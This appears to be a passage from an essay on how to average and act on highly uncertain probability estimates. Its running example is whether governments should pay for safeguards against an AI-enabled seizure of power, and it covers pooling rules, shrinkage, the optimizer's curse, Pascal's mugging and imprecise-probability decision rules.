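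The average number of civilisations is 100 in both versions, so accounting for uncertainty changes the chance of an empty galaxy but not the mean. With more realistic ranges, most of them log-uniform, Sandberg and colleagues got a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. They wanted to know how surprised anyone should be to find nobody else there. The mean was of little use for that question, and the important result was that 52% of the distribution fell below one civilisation.

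The expected benefit of a safeguard rises in proportion to the probability of catastrophe, so a funder choosing between safeguards needs the mean probability, not the share of low-risk cases. Suppose catastrophe requires two independent steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal credence. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of them are below 10%, but the mean of all four is 25%, which is also the product of the two 50% averages.

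Readers made the same objection to Bates. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss is 18%, which is the arithmetic mean, so there is no reason to use a geometric mean. The essay's own results also rule out an overall risk of 1.6%. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 forecasts was about 9.7%.

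That is still well below 18.7%, but the drop comes from the averaging method rather than from uncertainty. Bates got 18.7% by using geometric averaging at each step, which gave higher figures than ordinary averaging for steps that most respondents thought likely.

The headline figure was also sensitive to the most extreme answers. When Bates reran the simulation without them, the geometric mean rose to roughly 7%. Bates acknowledged that the method breaks down if answers to different steps are correlated, as they would be if a respondent was pessimistic about every step.

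Bates expected most measures that were cost-effective before the essay to remain so even at a lower probability. The worked example supports this. With the same costs and effects, a safeguard against loss of control would be worth 3.2 units at 1.6% and 19.4 units at 9.7%, both above its cost of 1 unit. The choice of average would change the decision only for safeguards that cost between 3.2 and 19.4 units.

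### When each average is defensible

Arithmetic averaging is right when one of several models is roughly correct and nobody knows which. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it on this ground and on grounds of consistency. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Geometric averaging of the odds gives every event 32.5%, so the three add up to less than 100%. One commenter suggested rescaling them to total 100%. The author replied that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

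The case for geometric averaging is strongest when people start with the same beliefs and then gather separate evidence. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, geometric averaging gives the same answer as a full Bayesian update on the other person's opinion, whereas arithmetic averaging does so only in trivial cases.

In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg compare two ways of averaging opinions, using a coin of unknown bias. One person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and another sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, which suggests a fair coin. Arithmetically averaging their opinions about the bias gives two peaks, one near 70% and one near 30%. Geometric averaging correctly gives a single peak at 50%, but it understates the strength of the combined evidence, because the result is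 what they would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses.

This does not justify taking a geometric average of the two seizure forecasts, because people in the coin example combine their whole range of opinions about the bias, while the forecasters have each given one probability for one event. Pettigrew and Weisberg also show that, for samples of equal size and a wide range of shared starting beliefs, geometric averaging of opinions about the bias produces a prediction for the next toss that is exactly the arithmetic mean of the two individual predictions.

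The result also holds for rare outcomes. Suppose two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. One sees no heads in 98 tosses and predicts a 1% chance of heads on the next toss. The other sees 10 heads in 98 tosses and predicts 11%. Combining their opinions about the bias geometrically gives a 6% chance of heads, which is the arithmetic mean of their predictions. Taking the geometric mean of the odds they predict would give about 3.4%.

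Forecasting records provide some support for the geometric mean, which was somewhat more accurate than the arithmetic mean on about 850 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. But most such questions are about ordinary events, and when an event doesn't happen, the usual accuracy scores are nearly the same for a forecast of 5% as for one of 0.1%. The difference between those probabilities matters a great deal to a funder deciding on the safeguard.

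Rival estimates of AI-enabled seizure of power look more like competing models than independent samples of the same process. The forecasters have read much the same evidence, but the low one thinks the record of mature democracies still applies, while the high one thinks automation makes it irrelevant. This favours arithmetic averaging, though not necessarily with equal weights. With forecasts of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, the safeguard is worth buying only if the higher forecast gets a weight of at least 5%, so someone who gives it 1% should not buy it.

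A counter-example in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, and another commenter's reply to it, show why choosing weights requires judgement. In the counter-example, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a great bargain. In the reply, the tenth person is right. Nine people are asked how likely they are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, and they guess from the sequence's length that it is almost impossible. The tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19.

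Anyone can dismiss a strange estimate of the chance of winning a lottery, because the rules fix the true odds. No such rules exist for AI-enabled seizures of power, so nobody can refute a high estimate. But that does not make the estimate well informed, and a forecaster who gives 1 in 10 has no database to support it.

### Does uncertainty favour caution?

People often reduce the expected-value argument to the claim that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution when the stakes are high. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that anyone who admits uncertainty about the future and follows scientific decision theory will arrive at the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that a lack of proof is no excuse for failing to guard against serious harm. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*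 concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautionary measures. It leaves their form open because it is written for people who don't think AI safety is worth discussing.

This is partly right. Buying the safeguard was the better choice even though the ministers had no proof of a serious risk and thought the true probability was likely below break-even. It is a mistake to refuse to act until a high probability has been established.

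Whether more uncertainty strengthens the case depends on where someone starts. For a minister whose median estimate is 0.1%, a range of 0.05% to 0.2% gives a mean of 0.11%, and the safeguard fails the expected-value test. It still fails with a range of 0.01% to 1%, where the mean is about 0.2%. It passes when the range widens to between 0.001% and 10%, which raises the mean to 1.1%. Widening the range favours caution because it raises the top values by much more than it can lower the bottom ones.

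Suppose a minister who was sure that the risk was 10% reads Steckler and decides that it could be anything from 0.001% to 10%. The mean falls from 10% to 1.1%, and the safeguard's expected benefit falls from 20 units to 2.2. If the safeguard costs 5 units, it was worth buying under the minister's original estimate but no longer is. The slogan therefore suits people who start with a low estimate and learn that they may be wrong, while people who start with a high estimate have reason to spend less when they become less certain.

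The safeguard's cost may be uncertain too. Suppose it is also log-uniform, between 0.1 and 10 units. The median is still 1 unit, but the mean is 2.15 units, so the expected benefit of 2.17 units now barely exceeds the expected cost. A cheap audit is unlikely to have so wide a range of costs, but a rule that slows the adoption of military AI might. It can also be unclear which choice is the cautious one. Bates gives the example of people delaying AI research out of caution and then dying in a pandemic that AI could have helped to cure.

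The slogan's other half, that uncertainty warrants research, holds when an answer could change the decision. If the ministers could learn the true value of p before choosing, they would buy the safeguard only when p was above 0.5%. On average this would save them about 0.57 units, so they should be willing to pay up to that much for the answer, which is more than half the price of the safeguard. Real research would be worth less because they would learn less from it, and results that arrived after they had signed the contract would be worth nothing for this purchase.

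## Should so uncertain an estimate guide policy at all?

An expected-value calculation needs a probability, or at least a weighted range of probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such numbers for the risk of human extinction from AI. Much of their argument also applies to any danger without a close precedent.

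### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases. Their estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose, which is good enough for setting a premium. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable record. Freitas-Groff used the extinction of animal species as one of his reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from such comparisons whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

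Nobody has a model of technological progress and politics as reliable as the theory used to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide.

Estimates of this risk have to rest on judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the published graph. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them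 for persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. The two answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

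Those figures depend on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. Yearly forecasts of coups in every country would supply that many in about five years, although the risk in some countries is above 1%. So we may be able to find out which forecaster exaggerates the chance of an ordinary coup, but that wouldn't show which one understands automated armies.

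Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models, for example, would have to explain to the companies and researchers who lost out why a speculative danger justified the ban. They do not extend this demand for public justification to private decisions, so a charitable funder can use any forecast it finds helpful.

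How much this matters for seizure of power depends on the safeguard. A ban on open models restricts people outside government, while a rule that the army must buy AI from several suppliers mostly restricts the government itself. Democracies have long accepted limits on government without estimating the probability of abuse. The United States limits presidents to two elected terms, and defenders of the limit don't have to say how likely a dictatorship would be without it. They can point to what people in power have done before. Seizures of power also have precedents, but human extinction does not.

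Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. They say that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make preventing it a top priority, but they question whether anyone can justify such a number.

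### Where their position stands now

They repeated the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, the paper contrasts AI risk probabilities with the actuarial data behind insurance prices and calls for resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, warns that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures.

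In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation built on similar ideas. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience.

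They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 talk published on the same website, defends the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" the trend breaks, for instance because AI has begun improving itself. This exception matters for seizure of power because a company might gain the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues by automating AI research first. Someone who doubts the probabilities can therefore still want early warning of one of the main routes to a seizure.

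### Can anyone avoid using a probability?

Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give numbers still rely on them. Calling a risk "negligible" gives a rough estimate of it, and readers may take the word to mean anything from 1 in 50 to 1 in a million. A policy that suits "a range of estimates" also has to suit some particular range. Stating numbers makes it easier to see where two people disagree and what would change their minds.

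Forecasts can also be useful for events that seem unique. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% about two weeks before the attack, while some commentators still insisted that Russia would not invade. But those forecasters could watch troops gathering at a border, and they learned within weeks whether they had been right. Forecasting isn't hopeless without close precedents, but this example gives little reason to trust a 30-year forecast about armies that don't exist yet.

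A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different objection in the comments, arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high.

This is correct but incomplete, because doing nothing is also a policy and needs a reason. The invented safeguard in the expected-value example had a break-even probability of 0.5%, so a minister who declines to buy it because the estimates are unreliable makes the same choice as one who is sure the risk is below 0.5%.

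Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This is a fair objection to halting AI development, but a weaker one to auditing the government's own military AI, since an audit takes away nobody's freedom. A government that plans to replace soldiers with machines is itself proposing a change that could endanger everyone else's freedom. By the same principle, it should have to show that the machines are safe, and critics shouldn't have to prove a probability of a coup.

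Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which an overall probability doesn't show. Someone could be certain that the risk was 10% and still not know whether an audit would cut it by a fifth or by a thousandth.

### Pulling a noisy estimate towards a prior

Someone willing to use probabilities may still doubt that they should take a rough estimate at face value. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against doing so in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

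Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three reviews averaging 5. Karnofsky describes a beer-rating site that accounts for this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With the same adjustment, the restaurant with three reviews would fall to about 3.97 stars, and the one with 200 would fall only to 4.70. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it moves a rating further towards the average when there are fewer real reviews.

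Karnofsky applies the same idea to estimates of how much good a project will do. Suppose that before seeing an estimate, someone's beliefs about the project's value follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how widely the values are spread. An analyst then produces an unbiased estimate of 10, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes' rule weights the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances, where the variance is the standard deviation squared. The result is:

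adjusted value = 10 ÷ (1 + s²)

With an estimate of 10, the adjusted value is 5 if s is 1. It falls to 1 if s is 3, and to about 0.1 if s is 10. A very unreliable estimate barely changes what the person believed beforehand.

Davidson's rough 10% is a natural candidate for this treatment, but the direction and size of the adjustment depend on the prior. The record of mature democracies would pull it towards 1% over 30 years, while someone who thinks AI adds almost nothing to the risk of a coup would pull it towards a thousandth of a percentage point. Analysts could instead shrink the estimated value of the safeguard towards that of a typical audit, a typical defence project or a typical attempt to prevent something that has never happened. Choosing among these reopens the reference class dispute that made the original estimate unreliable.

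Karnofsky concedes that reference classes are debatable and that he can't state the right prior for charities. When the beer site reduced its number of imaginary reviews, its rankings changed dramatically. One commenter, David Barry, considered an estimate that charities treating a parasitic disease could save a life for $100, assuming that the figure came from the top 5% of the range. With that same estimate, the prior expectation is $260 a life if the cost-effectiveness of most such charities varies by a factor of 10, and $4,500 if it varies by a factor of 10,000.

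The philosopher Toby Ord, also in the comments, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates. But he argued that Karnofsky had shown only that people calculate expected value badly, which is no reason to stop maximising it, and that a normal distribution is sometimes the wrong prior.

The shape of the prior can matter a great deal. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of being worth nothing and a 1% chance of being worth 10. This prior has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 3 raises the project's expected value to about 7.2. With a normal prior of the same mean and standard deviation, the same estimate would raise it to only about 1.1, because under that prior a true value near 10 is practically impossible. The value of safeguards against seizure of power may be more like the project's, since a check on automated armies is worth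 almost nothing if armies never automate but could be worth a great deal if they do.

It is also easy to apply shrinkage twice. The 1.1% mean in the expected-value example already came from a distribution that put most of its weight on low probabilities. If ministers accounted for the unreliability of the high estimates when they chose those weights, they should not discount the 1.1% again for the same reason. GiveWell partly disagrees, arguing in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* that a less well-supported estimate deserves less weight even after a Bayesian adjustment. This extra discount reflects a preference for well-understood options, which goes beyond correcting an error in the average.

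### Why the worst-looking risk is probably overestimated

Comparing many risks creates another problem, because the option with the highest estimated value is likely to be one whose value was overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose that option should therefore expect to be disappointed, even if every individual estimate is unbiased.

In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it will be disappointed by that much on average. With 30 options the disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

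The disappointment shrinks when the options differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007, they corrected an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first reported, and people pick the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and people pick the best option 92% of the time.

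An organisation that estimates the severity of 30 dangers and picks out the worst is in the same position. Its top risk is probably less severe than estimated, and so, to a lesser degree, are the others near the top. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that the problem can arise even when people choose causes informally, because they are still selecting the best-looking options from uncertain estimates. The problem mostly affects the claim that seizure of power deserves priority over other risks. A minister judging a single safeguard isn't picking the highest of 30 estimates, although whoever proposed it may have done so.

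The top risk can be overestimated and still be ranked correctly. If all the estimates are equally noisy and people shrink them towards the same prior, the figures change but their order doesn't. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrated this with ten labeled boxes of gold coins. One label was exact and read 50. The other nine were each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them read 60. All nine of those boxes held 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box with the highest label got five fewer coins than the exactly labeled box held.

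To apply this to AI risks, we would need to know whether estimates of seizure of power are noisier than estimates of misaligned AI takeover. Seizure has more historical precedents, but far fewer people have tried to forecast it. Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", which means using Bayes' rule to combine the estimates with a prior. Karnofsky recommends the same approach, which depends on the same disputed prior.

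### Is this a case of Pascal's mugging?

In a thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty. But however small a probability you give it, the stranger can name enough victims that the expected harm outweighs $10. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

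Karnofsky thinks shrinkage defeats the mugger's argument. With the same normal prior, if the claimed value of paying is X and the error in that claim has a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). That is about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.001 when X is 1,000, so a more extravagant threat should count for less. This result depends on the normal prior, and Ord said the correct distribution for a case like the mugger's has a different shape.

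Narayanan and Kapoor see reasoning like Pascal's in parts of the AI safety community. Some people treat the harm of extinction as practically unlimited because it would prevent all the lives that might follow. On that view, any probability of extinction above zero makes preventing it everyone's top priority.

At a probability of 10%, the safeguard in the expected-value example would break even if a seizure of power did only 50 units of harm instead of 1,000, so the case for it doesn't have to count trillions of future people. At a probability of 0.001%, a seizure would have to do 500,000 units of harm, 500 times the original assumption. Someone who accepts the low probability and then counts harm to the whole future of humanity until the safeguard breaks even is making the mugger's argument.

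If published estimates near 10% deserve some weight, this case is therefore far from a Pascal's mugging. Publication alone isn't a reason to give them weight, since a mugger could also claim a 10% chance that his threat is real. The better evidence is that people have often seized states, that they needed helpers to do it, and that companies and armies are visibly developing machines that could replace some of those helpers. None of this establishes a 10% probability, but other people can check it, unlike the mugger's claim.

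### The cost of ignoring what is hard to estimate

Some governments leave doubtful risks out of their assessments. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. It also reports that the UK treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden crisis.

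A likelihood floor is sensible in principle because officials cannot prepare for every imaginable danger, but this one would exclude few estimates of the risk of a seizure of power. A 10% chance over 30 years works out to a yearly risk about 350 times the floor, and even the rough estimate of 0.03% a year for an ordinary coup in a mature democracy is about 30 times higher. The floor would exclude the estimate of a sceptic who thinks AI adds only a thousandth of a percentage point to the risk over 30 years, or about 1 in 3 million a year.

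The two-year limit excludes much more. An army might take a decade to automate. The assessment would leave out the danger until it was two years away, even if every official involved put the eventual risk at 10%. A short horizon suits floods and strikes, which governments can prepare for once the threat is near, but it suits seizure of power poorly because some of the cheapest safeguards are terms in contracts that ministers sign years earlier.

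The likelihood floor can also rule out measures that are worth their cost. Suppose a disaster would cost £1 trillion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is £10 million a year, so a measure that cut the risk by a fifth would be worth £2 million a year. If it cost £1 million, the government should buy it. The measure would be worth almost as much against a slightly less likely disaster, but that disaster would be left off the list. A better rule would weigh likelihood and severity against the price of prevention.

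Mengesha and colleagues also warn against preparing too narrowly for the risks that do make the list. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but officials did not prepare for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. The likelihood floor did not cause this gap, since it had not kept pandemics off the register. The UK has since added a separate assessment of what its government could do in a range of emergencies, which depends less on predicting which emergency will occur.

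Officials who use a likelihood floor also have to estimate probabilities. To leave a risk out, they must judge that its chance is below 1 in 100,000 a year, and for AI-enabled seizure of power that judgement is at least as hard to defend as Davidson's 10%.

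## What follows if no single probability can be defended?

Suppose the ministers think the evidence is consistent with any chance of a seizure from 0.001% to 10%. They see no grounds for favouring one part of that range over another, so they refuse to assign weights. Without weights, they can't calculate a mean, so they need another rule for deciding whether to prioritize safeguards.

The hypothetical safeguard still costs 1 unit and reduces p, the probability of a seizure of power, by a fifth. A seizure would mean a loss of 1,000 units. The expected value is −1,000p without the safeguard and −1 − 800p with it. Adopting it therefore changes the expected value by 200p − 1, which is about −1 at the bottom of the probability range and +19 at the top.

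Decision theorists have proposed several rules for cases like this, mostly with bets in mind. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares most of them and assumes that the choice does not affect what happens, but a safeguard is supposed to do so. The rules still work if the ministers treat as uncertain two facts that buying the safeguard does not change: whether a seizure would succeed without the safeguard, and whether the safeguard would stop it.

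### Rules that pick an option

In what follows, E(d, p) is the expected value of option d when the probability is p.

Maximin expected utility judges each option by its lowest expected value anywhere in the set, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest:

choose the d with the largest value of: minimum over p of E(d, p)

Both options do worst when p is 10%. Buying is then worth −81 and declining −100, so the ministers buy.

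In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions will choose as if they were following this rule with some set of probabilities. The distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two gambles must find a mixture of them at least as good as either one, because the mixture hedges. The theorem doesn't show whether people ought to be averse to uncertainty or which set of probabilities the evidence supports.

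The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that people should also give some weight to the best case. With a weight α between 0 and 1 on the worst case, his rule is:

choose the d with the largest value of: α × (minimum over p of E(d, p)) + (1 − α) × (maximum over p of E(d, p))

If α is 1, this is maximin expected utility. If α is 0, only the best case counts, and the ministers decline because −0.01 is better than about −1. They buy if α is above roughly 5%, so even quite optimistic ministers would buy.

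Minimax regret works with shortfalls. An option's regret at a given p is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option at that p. The rule is:

choose the d with the smallest value of: maximum over p of (best available E at p − E(d, p))

Ministers who buy the safeguards can regret it by at most about 1 unit, if the risk turns out to be tiny, while ministers who decline can regret it by 19 units, if the risk is 10%. Buying is therefore again the better choice, because its largest possible regret is smaller.

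With two options and one unknown probability, each of these rules gives the same decision as using a single number from the range. Under maximin, that number is the top of the range, 10%. Under minimax regret it is the midpoint, about 5%, and under Hurwicz's rule it is a fraction α of the way up the range. Ministers who refuse to assign weights within the range and then adopt maximin therefore act as if the risk were 10%, about nine times the log-uniform mean of 1.1%.

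### Rules that only exclude options

Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if at least one probability in the set makes it the best choice:

d is permissible if, for some p, E(d, p) ≥ E(e, p) for every option e

Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, excludes an option only if one particular alternative beats it everywhere:

d is permissible unless some option e has E(e, p) > E(d, p) for every p

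The break-even probability of 0.5% lies inside the ministers' range, so either rule permits both choices. Troffaes notes that the two rules always give the same result when there are only two options.

E-admissibility and maximality can disagree when there are three options. Suppose a minister suggests a compromise that costs 0.6 units and cuts the risk by a tenth, which is half the full safeguard's protection for 60% of its cost. The compromise has a net benefit of 100p − 0.6. The full safeguard beats it when p is above 0.4%, and doing nothing beats it when p is below 0.6%. At least one alternative is therefore better at every probability, so E-admissibility excludes the compromise. Maximality permits it because neither alternative beats it across the whole range.

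Troffaes's argument against permitting such options applies here. The ministers could toss a fair coin and buy the full safeguard only if it lands heads. Their expected net benefit would be 100p − 0.5, which is higher than the compromise's at every probability. This favours E-admissibility, and it is also a reason to be wary of compromises that are not the best option on anyone's estimate.

Maximin can also recommend an option of that kind. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) describes a choice between a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, and a certain 0.4. The event's probability is between 25% and 75%. Either bet's expected value could be as low as 0.25, so maximin picks the certain 0.4. But at every probability in the range, one of the bets has an expected value of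 at least 0.5.

The usual complaint about the permissive rules is that they leave the choice unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people adopt sets of probabilities partly to represent options they cannot compare. That is reasonable as an account of belief, but the ministers still have to decide whether to sign the contract. Levi's full theory has a second stage, in which people choose among the options that survive the first by other considerations, such as security against bad outcomes. Ministers who compared those options by their lowest expected values would buy the safeguard.

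### What happens when the top of the range falls

Suppose the ministers become convinced that the risk cannot be above 0.4%, while the lower limit stays at 0.001%. The table also includes an upper limit of 0.8%, where the rules give different results.

| Rule | Top of 10% | Top of 0.8% | Top of 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | Buy (−81 against −100) | Buy (−7.4 against −8) | Decline (−4.2 against −4) |
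| Hurwicz | Buy if α is above about 5% | Buy if α is above about 62% | Decline |
| Minimax regret | Buy (1 against 19) | Decline (1 against 0.6) | Decline (1 against 0) |
| E-admissibility and maximality | Either | Either | Decline |

If the highest probability in the set is 0.4%, every probability is below the break-even point of 0.5%, so all the rules reject the safeguard. The highest probability is still 400 times the lowest. Lowering the lowest to zero would not change any of these decisions.

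The ministers in this example still have to argue about how likely a seizure is, because they must decide whether estimates above 0.5% belong in the set, although some people present robustness as a way to avoid that argument. In one respect, the top of the range matters even more than it did for expected value. A sceptic could defeat the expected-value case by giving little credence to probabilities between 1% and 10%, but under maximin the sceptic has to exclude them altogether, because the rule ignores how much credence they deserve. Steckler's evidence about offline helicopters and slow procurement is better suited to making a high estimate look unlikely than to ruling it out.

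Maximin also supports safeguards less strongly than this example suggests. Suppose the ministers are unsure whether the safeguard works, and think it might cut the risk by anything from nothing to a fifth. The worst case for buying is now a 10% risk and a useless safeguard, which is worth −101. Declining is worth −100 at worst, so maximin favours declining. Hurwicz's rule does too, whatever the value of α, because buying also has the lower best case. Minimax regret still favours buying, because the largest possible regret is about 1 from buying and 19 from declining. Regret is therefore a better argument for having the government try an untested audit, since worst-case reasoning counts against any measure that might fail.

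### Can a rational person refuse to name a number?

All these rules assume that the ministers can reasonably refuse to give a single probability. But Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person would always have a precise probability.

Elga begins with a case that seems to favour the other side. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unjustified. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks that a set of probabilities is "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On Joyce's view, the set should contain every assignment of probabilities that the evidence does not exclude, and even a person with unlimited time and computing power should have a set, because they would still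 lack evidence.

Elga objects that nobody has a good account of how someone with such beliefs should act. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other, and tells you about both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. But A is a good bet only if the chance of rain is below 60%, and B only if it is above 40%. Your range includes probabilities above 60% and below 40%, so the permissive rules let you refuse A and then B.

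Governments could make the same mistake. Suppose ministers decline the 1-unit safeguard in spring, which is permissible because the risk might be below 0.5%. In autumn, when the first offer has lapsed, they pay 3 units for another measure that also cuts the risk by a fifth. That is permissible too, because the risk might be above 1.5%. Whatever the true probability, they have paid 2 units more than necessary for the same protection.

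Stricter rules avoid this. One such rule is to always bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. Someone who follows it would place a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Elga points out that evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45% is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45. The same objection applies to minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule in the safeguard example, since both lead the ministers to act on one number even though they have refused to name one.

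Elga also considers rules that connect choices over time. Under one rule, refusing A might narrow your range to between 60% and 80%, so that you then accept B, although refusing a bet is no evidence about the weather. Under another, you refuse A with a plan to accept B, and keep to the plan. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. If she has already refused A, accepting or refusing B has the same consequences for her as if nobody had offered her A. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B after refusing A, yet leave her free to refuse B if A was never offered.

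This is less convincing for a government than for Sally. Ministers can sign contracts and pass laws that bind them in autumn, and they have to explain both decisions to the public. They can also consider both measures together in spring. The 3-unit measure is then worse than the 1-unit safeguard at every probability, so even maximality excludes it.

### Replies to Elga

Elga had said that maximin expected utility could also lead someone to refuse both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defended the rule in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga (2012) conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A person who follows maximin and thinks ahead knows that they will accept B if they have accepted A, because the two bets together guarantee $5, and that if they refuse A they will refuse B and end up with nothing. So they accept both.

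But maximin has another problem, which Elga also mentions: it can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. An example by the philosopher Roger White shows how. Suppose you have no idea whether a claim is true. Someone who knows writes "true" on one side of a fair coin and "false" on the other, putting the correct answer on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability for heads is 50%. The coin lands with "true" facing up, which means it landed heads only if the claim is true. Your probability for heads must now match your probability for the claim, so it spreads from 50% to the whole range from 0 to 100%.

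Now suppose you could win $15 on heads or lose $10 on tails. Before you look, the bet is worth $2.50. After you look, its lowest expected value is −$10, so you would turn it down. If you knew you would have to decide after looking, maximin would have you pay up to $2.50 to avoid looking. If the same rule gave a government reason to pay not to see the results of an experiment on secret loyalties, that would be a serious drawback of the rule.

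Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* uses White's example against Joyce. The Reflection Principle says roughly that if you know what you will believe tomorrow, you should believe it today. You know that your range for heads will widen whichever word comes up, so it seems it should already be wide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that each member of your imaginary committee obeys the principle. The two possible results move each member's probability in opposite directions, and only the committee's overall range looks the same after either result.

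Joyce also holds that accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, is what makes beliefs rational. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, argue that he can't hold both views. Statisticians usually want a measure of accuracy under which people always expect their own probabilities to score better than any others, and no numerical measure does this for sets of probabilities.

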